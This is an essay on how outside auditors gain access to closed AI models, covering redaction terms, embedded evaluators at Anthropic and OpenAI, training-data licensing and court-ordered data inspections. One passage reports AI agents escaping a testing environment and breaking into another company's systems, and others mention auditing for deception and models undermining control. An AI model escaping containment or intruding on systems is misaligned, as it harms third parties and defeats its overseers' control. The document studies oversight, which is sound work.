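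Defenders of the anticommons prediction can reply that widespread infringement is not a reliable solution. Scientists avoided collecting licences partly because owners seldom sued them, and Walsh and colleagues leave open whether that can last. If owners became stricter, or universities began to enforce their own warnings, scientists would have to start collecting permissions even though the rights were no more scattered than before. The surveys show that scattered rights need not create an anticommons in practice, at least while most users can ignore those rights without consequences.

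Whether patents are worth having depends on more than their effect on later inventions. In *How Do Patents Affect Research Investments?*, Williams (2017) also asks whether patents encourage people to invent in the first place and whether the disclosures they require help others. A patent could slow later research and still be worthwhile if the original discovery depended on it.

### Legal rights and physical control

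The results are easier to reconcile if we separate legal rights from physical control. A patent owner who wants to stop a scientist has to find out about the experiment, decide it is worth a lawsuit, and win. Until then the scientist can keep working. A laboratory with the only colony of a certain mouse can stop the same scientist without a patent, by ignoring a request for mice.

An outside auditor who wants to examine a closed AI model is mostly in the second position. The weights are on computers that the developer owns or rents, and the auditor cannot replace them by training a similar model, because testing a similar model would not answer questions about this one. Deployment logs are even harder to replace, since they record conversations that have already taken place. Whoever controls the weights or logs can refuse access without going to court. But anyone can download a model with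 published weights, as Sheshadri and colleagues did with Llama for their auditing experiments, so an owner who objects to a particular use has to rely on the licence.

Publishers and other owners of training data look more like patent holders. They may have a good legal claim over the text, but they do not control the developer's copy and could not physically stop an auditor from reading it. Auditors still cannot count on the freedom that biologists had, because the developer has to hand the copy over. A developer has lawyers and signed contracts, and is likely to treat other people's rights more as the industry scientists did, most of whom checked for patents, than as the academics did, who hardly ever checked. A publisher's claim can therefore stop an audit if the developer chooses to respect it, or if the developer would rather not share the data anyway and uses the claim as a reason.

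## What does the developer control, and on what terms does it let auditors in?

The developer of a closed model can usually keep an outside auditor away just by ignoring requests for access. Contracts and legal rights matter more once the developer lets an auditor in, because it may then want to limit what the auditor sees and tells others.

A developer can control auditors' access separately from what they publish. It can decide who may come, for how long, and which models, records and employees they may examine. It can also limit how much of what they learn reaches the public. During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave auditors deeper access than before but kept much of their control over publication.

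### Ways to refuse

Much of what an auditor wants to see is a trade secret, meaning information that is valuable because competitors lack it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A developer may show its trade secrets to an auditor, but careless sharing can end their legal protection, so developers ask auditors to sign a confidentiality agreement first. The auditor may then repeat only what the agreement allows. The agreement often includes a redaction right, which lets the developer read the auditor's report before publication and remove information from it.

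Employees owe their employer confidentiality, so a developer can decide which of them an auditor may talk to and whether the auditor may publish what they say.

Anyone who tests a model through an ordinary account has to accept the developer's terms of service, and the developer can close the account of anyone who breaks them. The developer can also build limits into the product. Anthropic restricted the use of its model Claude Fable 5 for research on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, and at first hid the restriction from users. In a later apology, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic said it had hidden the safeguards because people can probe visible ones, which therefore take longer to get right, while hidden ones could ship quickly with few false alarms. It called this "the wrong tradeoff" and made the limits visible. A hidden limit can be worse for an outside researcher than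 an open refusal, because the researcher may mistake the safeguard's effect for a weakness of the model.

### Who gets in, and what they can examine

A developer can refuse access even to a government body. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute for testing. In December, the company still described its work with the UK's AI Security Institute as an important collaboration.

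Developers that invite auditors also choose them. Experts quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) worry about this, since an auditor who hopes to be invited again has a reason not to offend the developer.

Until recently, invited auditors often saw only the final checkpoint, the saved copy of a model the company was about to release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this access is too late and too narrow. A company may use a model internally long before release, and some of the most serious risks could arise then. Many risks also depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. Apollo, a nonprofit-style evaluator in this market, has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do the deeper work itself, but an incident in 2026 supports its case.

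In that incident, OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Apollo points out that the problem arose long before the final checkpoint. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, later investigated the agents' behaviour. This was the only outside investigation, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026). Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and worked through seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved in the breach, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

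Each of these terms limits what investigators can conclude. They often discover the most useful question only after reading the records, and a fixed list makes that question harder to pursue. Without the model, they could not rerun the situation to see whether the behaviour was a fluke. The outside evidence on this incident came from a six-day visit. METR's president later testified about the incident to a US Senate subcommittee. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), he stressed that policymakers need reliable facts about what people have observed AI systems do.

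Goyal and colleagues also measured how much restricted access harms different kinds of audit. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, then varied how much of a model's internal activity they could see, how many queries they could make and how large they were. They gave these artificial auditors three jobs:

- **Estimating unfairness.** The auditors estimated how differently 1,650 small models treated two groups. More queries and a larger auditor helped more than a deeper view of the model.
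- **Catching doctored answers.** The auditors judged whether a developer had reported a model's real answer or its answer to a different input. A view of the internal activity was decisive.
- **Detecting lies.** The auditors judged replies from four large language models. Seeing the first internal layer mattered most, and extra queries and computing power helped modestly.

A developer that won't reveal a model's internals could therefore offer a fairness auditor more queries instead. Extra queries are a poor substitute if the auditor suspects the developer of tampering with the answers, and a developer that does tamper has the most reason to refuse access to the internals. The first two jobs used tiny models built for the experiment, so the number of extra queries needed to make up for missing access may be very different for a frontier model.

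### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, on its next large assessment, which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the team at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. That comes to roughly 137 working days, compared with at most 18 for the Hugging Face investigation. METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

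METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. It was uncertain about both figures and would not have been surprised by a speed-up of 1.3 or 3 times.

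Anthropic had much more control over what METR could publish than over METR's access. It could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether METR's findings depended heavily on the redacted material. METR shared its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

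Readers can still examine part of the case, including how METR analysed Anthropic's test scores. On an index that combines many tests, METR estimated that the scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gave 1.4, so an outsider can argue about which method is best.

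Outsiders cannot check METR's interpretation of the evidence that Anthropic removed. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. Removing it therefore leaves a larger gap than if its meaning were obvious, because readers have to trust METR's judgment.

The redaction right did not stop METR from criticising Anthropic. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same risk report. Its central estimate there was just below 2, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one indicator implied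 a factor of 1.97.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had the same right to redact this review, yet METR published a less reassuring conclusion than the company's. Someone with only the public report could not have made the comparison.

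For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read the risk report with and without redactions and commented on what Anthropic had removed. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR drew on a version containing five passages missing from the public one and got answers to more than two dozen questions, but did not judge whether Anthropic was right to withhold non-public evidence. For METR's first Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR test internal models, and METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then had a say over which non-public evidence METR could use publicly.

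### How the October terms differ

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that outside evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. But Reuters reported on October 13 that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. One person who knew of past dealings with the companies said disputes arise because information that a company considers crucial intellectual property may also be what an auditor needs to judge a model's risk. Anthropic announced new terms on October 15, while METR's assessment was still under way.

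Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Its members are embedded evaluators, meaning outside auditors who work inside the developer's offices and systems. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six people and Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic can still redact information in set categories, including customer data.

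METR's report of November 5 appeared three weeks after the October terms were announced, but it was not published under them. Anthropic had the right to redact *any* non-public information from that report. Embedded evaluators are brought in to see non-public information, so this right covers almost everything they learn. It let Anthropic remove a passage without arguing that it belonged to a protected category, as the October terms require.

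The practical effect of the new terms depends on how broad the categories are and who decides what fits them. Anthropic's announcement cites computing and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material, and METR had relied on data about computing power. If a broad category protects such material, Anthropic could remove much of the same evidence under the new terms. But it would find it harder to justify cutting a passage just because it was embarrassing.

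### OpenAI's November agreements

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September. On November 16 the company announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, but their terms fell well short of that promise. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, said its access was "not comparable" to an employee's.

According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff get six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' raw chains of thought. They can also read selected tests, many past transcripts, and safety cases, which are written arguments that a system is safe enough. Transluce may ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. OpenAI must also approve each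 staff member and can screen for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

Transluce has editorial control over its report, with two restrictions. OpenAI sees the report before release and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also may not publish any results about internal-only models. The second restriction is significant because a model may pose serious risks even if a company only uses it internally, and Transluce could find such a risk during the pilot but have no right to publish it.

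The finding would still reach people outside management, because Transluce will give its full report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can also hear complaints about access or redactions. This helps if the committee is willing to overrule the company, but the public would have to trust it to do so.

Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they will examine whether models try to undermine attempts to align or control them during training, testing and internal use. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes what Apollo may publish. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what an OpenAI employee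 tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish the fact independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

The other two agreements have narrower aims. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. METR can sample saved versions of the model, the model's outputs and monitoring records, and it sets its own priorities within the agreed limits. Goodfire will analyse the internal activity of models during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks much like contract work.

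The terms that auditors have disclosed compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Time and staff | Entry | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face investigation at OpenAI | 3 people, 6 days | Seven agreed questions, no queries to the main model | OpenAI can redact any non-public information |
| METR at Anthropic, August to October | About 2.5 full-time staff, 11 weeks | Internal data and about 15 interviews, with limits on systems and unreleased models | Anthropic can redact any non-public information; METR can disclose this |
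| Anthropic's October terms for METR | 6 people | Employee-like access | No veto; redaction in set categories, including customer data |
| Apollo at OpenAI | 6 people, 4 months | Selected models, training data, records and staff | OpenAI can request redaction of confidential information, but not for being unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | 6 weeks | A few models, selected tests, transcripts and safety cases | OpenAI can request redaction of non-public information; no results on internal-only models |

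Critics focused on the assessors' limited access to OpenAI. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack. Von Arx argued that employees help auditors find their blind spots. An employee who doubts a safety claim may also be reluctant to explain why if management will hear about the conversation.

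OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that nobody has yet set standards for this kind of work, and that it expects to work more closely with the assessors. Its head of frontier assurances said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Mowshowitz accepts that the chosen groups are credible and that OpenAI invited them voluntarily, but still considers the programme a retreat from Altman's promise.

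Most of these auditors can at least describe the limits they worked under, a right that Apollo calls "meta-transparency" and considers essential. A reader who knows that a company removed key evidence can put less weight on the conclusion, but cannot tell whether the missing evidence would make the model look safer or more dangerous.

### Anthropic's refusal to Parliament

The dispute over METR's redactions soon reached the British Parliament. On November 27 Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused on December 4. She wrote that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers. She accepted that the refusal made it hard for others to verify METR's work and called this a trade-off that Anthropic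 continued to assess.

Byrne (2026) answered the same day. He accepted that there could be a case for not publishing the material, but said this did not rule out showing it to a committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by December 11. He added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were "prioritising competition with their peers over public safety".

Byrne has the better argument on the narrow request. Rival developers would learn nothing from a report that stayed inside the committee. Anthropic could object that a copy might leak, but White did not raise this. Byrne's broader accusation is harder to settle. Anthropic says AI is advancing dangerously fast, and anyone who believes this has a public-safety reason to keep methods for faster progress away from rivals. The same secrecy protects Anthropic's lead, so no one can tell from the redactions alone which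 reason mattered more.

### Whose interest each limit protects

According to Reuters, companies also fear that embedded auditors could take proprietary information to competitors. They have discussed having employees watch auditors at work and barring auditors from working at two companies at once. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest and cool-off periods, which usually keep someone out of a competing role for a while. Such rules protect secrets, but they also reduce the number of available auditors and make it harder for one person to compare companies.

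Theft is also a realistic concern. In its August security update, METR (2026) reported that attackers had stolen a key to public models in March and used up many of its credits. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes they got no sensitive information in either case, but it called both incidents near-misses. Developers have tightened security in response to risks of this kind. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* lists new practices for outside evaluators among its security changes, and OpenAI supplies devices for Transluce to use on site. Because these measures address theft from an auditor's own computers, that risk better justifies controlling where auditors work than removing evidence from their reports.

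Some limits on access protect people other than the developer. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups designed studies of real conversations. Anthropic collected the data with a privacy-preserving tool, and the researchers received only aggregate figures. Customer confidentiality raises the same issue for an auditor who wants complete logs.

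| Limit | Stated reason | Whose interest or right |
|---|---|---|
| Redactions from METR's November report | Could accelerate other developers | The developer's, though slower rivals might also benefit the public |
| Refusal to Parliament | Commercial sensitivity; could accelerate other developers | The same |
| Anthropic's general limits on public disclosure | Misuse by malicious actors; commercial sensitivity | The public's and the developer's |
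| Redaction of customer data | Confidentiality | Customers' right |
| Aggregate usage data only | Privacy | Users' right |
| Observers and limits on working elsewhere | Secrets could reach rivals | The developer's |
| Approval of Transluce's staff | Security, confidentiality, conflicts of interest | Mostly the developer's |
| Limits on employee-like access at OpenAI | No industry standards yet; access will deepen | No outside right named |
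| No results on OpenAI's internal-only models | None in Transluce's announcement | No outside right named |
| Narrow terms of the Hugging Face investigation | Firms' general concern for trade secrets and privacy, as Goyal and colleagues describe it | Mixed |
| Hidden limits in Fable 5 | Fast release, few false alarms | The developer's and users' |

Anthropic's answer to the secrecy problem is to give evaluators deep access and let them share evidence and reasoned conclusions with everyone else. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, doubts that this is enough. She argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that auditing works well when a company makes clear, standard claims that someone can confirm or refute. AI companies seldom make such claims about the risk of losing control of AI, and researchers have no settled way to measure it. She therefore thinks other experts need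 to see the evidence and debate what it means. The uncertainty over METR's redacted evidence is an example of the problem she describes.

Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Shared standards could narrow disputes over access and reporting, but a developer would still have to agree to them or be required by law to follow them.

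The source of a limit also determines who can remove it. If commercial sensitivity is the only obstacle, Anthropic can send its research data to a parliamentary committee without asking anyone else. But to hand over a document that a customer entered in confidence, it may need the customer's consent or a law that overrides the contract.

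## Can owners and suppliers of training data keep an auditor out?

Someone who merely owns text in a training set usually can't stop an audit directly. Copyright restricts copying, but an auditor can learn a lot by searching the developer's existing copy. A supplier with a contract may be in a stronger position, because the developer may have promised not to show the material to anyone else. Owners can also obstruct audits indirectly, because a developer that fears a copyright suit has a reason to hide its training data from everybody, including auditors who have no interest in copyright.

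### Whose consent an inspection needs

American copyright law gives an owner control over copying, adapting and distributing a work, and over performing or displaying it in public, but not over reading it. An auditor who searches a scraped newspaper article in a developer's office doesn't obviously do any of the things the owner controls, even if the developer had no right to copy the article. Search software does make temporary copies as it runs, and an owner could argue that these infringe. European law covers temporary copies more broadly, with exceptions. An auditor who takes the data away makes a new copy, and needs either permission or a defence such as fair use, the American rule that allows some uses of copyrighted work without consent.

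Under the EU's data protection regulation, showing personal data to an auditor counts as processing it, so the developer needs a legal ground. Consent is only one of six possible grounds, which also include a legal duty and a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's own. Someone whose name appears on a scraped page may therefore be able to object to the use of her details, but she can't shut an auditor out of the whole data set. The developer may still have to mask details that the auditor doesn't need.

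Contracts can add restrictions that neither body of law contains, so the answer varies with how the developer got the data:

| Training data | Who has a claim | Consent needed for an auditor to search it at the developer's offices |
|---|---|---|
| Scraped public pages | Copyright owners, people named in the text | Usually none |
| Licensed archives | The publisher or other data licensor | Depends on the licence |
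| Purchased or commissioned data | The vendor, unless the developer bought all the rights | Depends on the purchase contract |
| Users' conversations | Users and business customers | Depends on privacy law and on what the developer promised them |
| Text from the developer's own models | The developer | None, unless the text repeats someone else's confidential material |
| Text from another company's model | That company, through its terms of service | Usually none |

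In the last row, if the other company's terms prohibited using its model's answers for training, an auditor might discover the breach. That gives the developer a strong reason to refuse access, even though the other company has no veto.

### Licences that outsiders can't read

Suppliers are most likely to be able to block an auditor when the training data comes from licensed archives. Peukert, who studies the economics of data, wrote in 2025 that OpenAI had signed licensing deals with Reddit, *The Guardian* and News Corp, and that Google, Anthropic and Amazon had made their own. He describes a patchwork of private agreements, each setting who can train on which data and under what conditions.

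An auditor can't learn from the announcement of such a deal whether the developer may show the archive to a third party. If the contract is secret, outsiders can only infer that the supplier has a veto from clauses that commercial licences often contain.

A confidentiality clause in a data licence may obstruct an auditor less than a clause on permitted recipients. Published newspaper articles are not secret, so a confidentiality clause is more likely to protect the price, the technical format or unpublished material. A clause on recipients might, for example, limit access to "employees and contractors working for the developer". That would cover a consultant whom the developer pays, but it might exclude an unpaid team that insists on its independence. The clause would then favour the less independent auditor, probably unintentionally.

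Licences may also contain exceptions for courts and regulators, or give the licensor a right to inspect how the developer uses its material. An auditor has to ask the developer what its licences say. If the developer says its suppliers forbid access, the auditor should ask to see the clause, with the price blacked out if necessary.

OpenAI has agreed to show Apollo's embedded evaluators selected training data, which is some evidence that suppliers don't block every voluntary inspection. But the selection may leave out licensed text.

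Even a real veto over one archive need not stop an audit. If twenty licensors each had a 90% chance of agreeing, an auditor would probably not get every consent, but one who could work with whatever the willing licensors released would see eighteen archives on average. That is enough to estimate how much of a data set consists of news. It is much less useful for ruling something out, because a handful of documents that taught a model a hidden behaviour could be in a missing archive.

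The developer could also run the auditor's searches itself and hand over only the counts, so that no new person would see the licensor's text. For example, to check whether a model had trained on the questions from a standard test, the auditor could supply the questions and receive the number of matches in each archive. But the auditor would have to trust the developer's search.

### What Europe's public summaries reveal

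The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls the required form a "common minimal baseline". The summary gives an auditor a rough outline of the sources but no access to them, and it is least detailed about the sources where contracts are most likely to affect access.

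Developers must identify large training data sets individually but may describe smaller ones together. They must also indicate whether they made licensing agreements with rights holders or their representatives, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*. A reader may therefore learn that licences exist, but not who granted them or on what terms.

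The rules for other private data are looser still. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes the AI Office, the Commission body responsible for the template, as saying that developers have to list data sets from other third parties "only if publicly known". Otherwise a description "in a general manner" is enough. But for scraped pages, developers have to list the main internet domains they took content from. Smaller companies need to list only the top 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

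The Commission chose this level of detail partly to protect trade secrets. According to Mondaq, the aim is aggregate transparency, and developers don't have to identify the particular works they used. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says rights holders can use the summary to assess what type of content developers used and whether they followed the conditions for lawful text and data mining.

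An outside auditor could make these summaries more valuable by checking them against the data. Readers currently have only the developer's word that the list of domains is complete, or that the "general" description of a private data set is fair.

### How newspapers searched OpenAI's training data

Copyright lawsuits provide the best public record of outsiders examining a closed developer's training data. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other news organisations followed. During discovery, when each side in an American lawsuit has to give the other relevant evidence, the newspapers wanted to know which of their articles OpenAI had used.

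OpenAI offered to let its opponents in the lawsuit inspect its training data. The Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order Re* (2024), which both sides negotiated and Magistrate Judge Ona Wang approved that October, set the rules. Inspectors had to give five days' notice and go to OpenAI's offices in San Francisco or another secure location that it chose. There they used a secured laptop connected to a computer that held the data. If given prior notice, OpenAI had to make a reasonable effort to keep the data available around the clock so that long searches could run.

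Lawyers and their experts could inspect the data if they signed a non-disclosure agreement and OpenAI received their names five business days in advance. The data was for "attorneys' eyes only", a category that normally keeps material from the client's own staff. Inspectors could not bring phones, cameras or storage devices into the room. OpenAI's staff could watch the inspectors from outside the room, but only to prevent unauthorised recording, copying or transmission.

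Inspectors could use their own software if they licensed it, paid for it and submitted it for approval a week ahead, and OpenAI could not unreasonably refuse. They could take notes on a separate computer, including file names and statistics such as the number of matches, but could not copy any training data into the notes. If they needed an extract for a court filing, they saved it in a special folder. OpenAI then had seven business days to produce it or object, and a judge would settle any dispute the two sides could not resolve.

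METR had no judge to appeal to when Anthropic removed information from its report.

A parallel order, the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order Re* (2025), applied nearly identical rules to data that Microsoft held for post-training, the later stages that shape a model's behaviour. Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024) reports that in a separate case, brought by authors in California, the inspection computer had to be kept off the internet and other networks.

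Neither New York protocol includes a step for getting consent from data licensors, and neither excludes licensed archives. OpenAI's protocol covers data used to train the relevant models, whoever supplied it. This shows that a developer and a court could arrange an inspection without writing suppliers' permission into the procedure, though the suppliers may still have had rights. Commercial confidentiality clauses often make an exception for evidence that a court requires, and OpenAI may have dealt with its suppliers privately. An exception for court orders would not cover an auditor who was simply invited.

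### What went wrong in the inspection room

The Times asked for information about the training data in February 2024, more than seven months before the protocol took effect. Each side blames the other for the delay. OpenAI says it made data available in early June and offered effectively the same protocol months before the newspapers accepted it.

In a joint letter to the judge on November 1, the newspapers reported nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week of the inspection. They complained that OpenAI had refused to install some software, installed other packages late or incorrectly, and shut down running searches. Their lawyers and experts had spent 27 person-days on the inspection and found millions of the newspapers' works in the data, but the newspapers believed they were far from finished.

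OpenAI gave a different account in the same letter. It said it had organised hundreds of terabytes of text for the inspectors, built a powerful virtual machine for searching it, and installed hundreds of tools. It blamed the disruptions on the newspapers' consultants, who had apparently overwhelmed the file system with malformed searches, and said the problems stopped once the consultants managed the system's resources properly. It added that some of the software they requested was for geospatial or audio data, that some didn't exist, and that inspectors from other lawsuits had worked without such problems.

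The amount of data explains part of the difficulty whichever account is right. A hundred terabytes of English text is roughly 17 trillion words, which would take one person well over 100,000 years to read without a break. Access to training data on this scale means permission to run software on it, and an auditor with a laptop and a bad search tool may learn very little. The newspapers argued that OpenAI should identify their works in the data, and asked the judge to make it admit which ones it had used to train each of eight families of GPT models. OpenAI replied that the written requests covered nearly 20 million works and amounted to almost 500 million separate questions.

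A worse mishap followed in mid-November. According to Futurism, the newspapers' side had spent more than 150 hours searching since the start of the month when OpenAI engineers erased the search data on one of the machines. OpenAI recovered most of it, but not the folder structure and file names. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, OpenAI disputes that it destroyed anything. It says the Times had asked for a change to the machine's set-up, which wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive that the Times was wrongly using for storage. OpenAI says no actual data was lost and the Times only needed to run its searches again.

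Either version would worry an auditor, because the newspapers had stored their work on a machine the other side controlled, and the protocol restricted what they could take out. An auditor under similar rules would want protected storage for its programs and results, and a record of every change the developer's engineers made to the machine.

The dispute was first about broken tools, but the newspapers now allege deception. In July, News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to penalise OpenAI for allegedly hiding its ability to search the training data. OpenAI's side had told the judge in September 2024 that the company did not have tools to search the data efficiently. The newspapers argue that an OpenAI witness contradicted this in his second round of testimony, in April 2026, and that the company had already run several searches for their content. The public version of the motion blacks out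 much of his testimony, so outsiders can't judge how closely those searches matched what the newspapers wanted.

OpenAI rejects the accusation. In its August reply, it called the motion an "end run around proving their case" and said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on discovery (quoted in MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’*, 2026).

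The disputes behind the motion also concerned court orders for chat logs, and by the newspapers' count they had taken at least fourteen motions, eleven hearings and six court-ordered settlement conferences. Unlike most auditors, the newspapers had large legal budgets and a judge who could compel answers. Their dispute was with the company that held the data, and none of the obstacles described in the court papers came from a licensor refusing to let the inspectors in.

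### The anticommons over training

Copyright may still create an anticommons at an earlier stage, when a developer wants to train a model. Ponton (2024) argues in *The Tragedy of the AI Anticommons* that AI is vulnerable because models learn from works belonging to millions of rights holders. She warns that if all of them could enforce a right to refuse, it "could signal the end of AI before we know it".

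Finding and dealing with so many owners would be expensive even if nearly all of them agreed, which supports Ponton's concern. A developer that needed permission from five million owners and spent $100 of staff time on each would spend $500 million before paying any owner for their work. Ponton considers private intermediaries and compulsory licences as solutions, and proposes borrowing from bankruptcy law. A court can order everyone with a claim against a bankrupt company to seek payment from a single trust instead of suing the company one by one. A similar trust for copyright owners would replace millions of negotiations with one procedure.

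Peukert is more worried about who can afford the negotiations. Large developers can pay for lawyers and exclusive archives, while new companies and small creators get left out. He favours a statutory or collective licence, under which developers would pay a regulated fee and a public authority or collecting society would distribute the money. Collecting societies such as the Copyright Clearance Center in the United States and VG WORT in Germany already offer AI licences. Peukert discloses that VG WORT represents him as a rights holder.

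Ponton's prediction depends on courts giving the owners an effective right to refuse, and early American rulings partly denied them that right. OpenAI cites two June 2025 decisions, in cases against Anthropic and Meta, that found AI training to be fair use. It doesn't mention that the judge in the Anthropic case refused to extend fair use to pirated books the company kept in a permanent library.

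Owners of ordinary text also compete with one another, so a developer that can't get one newspaper's archive can often train on another's. An anticommons over training is therefore more likely if most owners refuse together, or if the developer needs data with no close substitute, such as decades of records in a specialised field.

An auditor needs each source more than a developer does in training, because nothing can substitute for the data that a particular model learned from. But owners have much less power to refuse an auditor, because most of those whose refusal could matter to a developer have no right to stop someone from searching the copy the developer already made.

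Owners also have less to lose from an audit than from training. A newspaper may lose readers to a chatbot that learned from its articles, so it has reason to demand a share of the profits or refuse altogether. An auditor who counts those articles in a secure room takes no readers away and earns nothing from the text. A data licensor whose consent is legally necessary might still refuse, because consenting brings it no income and a small risk of a leak. Using secure rooms and reporting counts without extracts reduce that risk, but they don't give an indifferent licensor a reason to respond.

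### Owners who want the audit

Some owners would welcome an audit. The newspapers spent years trying to get into OpenAI's data to find out how much of their work was there. A licensor might want to know whether the developer used its archive only for the agreed models, and whether it deleted the archive when the licence ended. If the licensor's fee depends on use, it would also want someone to check the developer's figures, as musicians and authors do when they send accountants to examine royalty statements.

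Such a licensor has bargaining power that ordinary auditors lack, because it can refuse to hand over a valuable archive unless the developer agrees to inspection by an independent expert. That inspection right might cover only the licensor's own material, but an auditor looking for dangerous biological data or leaked test questions needs to search everyone's. The developer might also object that one licensor's expert would see a rival's archive, which is a stronger objection than a general appeal to secrecy.

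Developers can be less willing to allow an audit when the owners of training data have an interest in what it might find. In *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) reviewed six developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and found that leading developers withheld training data because of competition and legal and reputational risks. Their findings predate the embedded evaluators of 2026, but the legal risk remains. If an auditor reports that a data set contains two million pirated books, their owners may sue, and a court might order the auditor to hand over its notes.

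Permission from every copyright owner to inspect the data would leave the developer just as exposed to lawsuits, because the owners could consent to the audit and then sue over the results. The threat of a lawsuit therefore differs from a veto, which permission would remove, and it needs a different remedy. A developer with that worry would want a settlement of the underlying claims, or an assurance that the auditor's safety findings will not become evidence about copyright. The assurance would suit the developer and the safety auditor, but it would ask the owners to give up the evidence that made them want an audit.

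## Can cloud hosts and customers keep an auditor from deployment logs?

Cloud hosts and customers can often keep an auditor from deployment logs. A cloud host can refuse access when it is the only company that keeps the logs. A business customer can sign a contract that forbids sharing them or stops anybody from keeping them. Individual users have much weaker protection. An auditor must first find out how a request reached the model, since each cloud service that sells a model has its own rules about who stores what.

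### One request to the developer's own service

Suppose an employee of an insurance company asks Claude Fable 5.2 to check a claim for signs of fraud. The insurer buys access directly from Anthropic and has no special arrangement. Anthropic runs the model, returns the answer, and keeps both the request and the answer for 30 days.

The 30-day rule applies to Anthropic's most capable models, which it calls covered models and which include Fable and Mythos. Anthropic says in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* that it needs the records to detect attacks that span many requests, such as hundreds of slightly different versions of one forbidden prompt. The rule took effect on June 9, 2026, and under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* it overrides any earlier promise to keep nothing.

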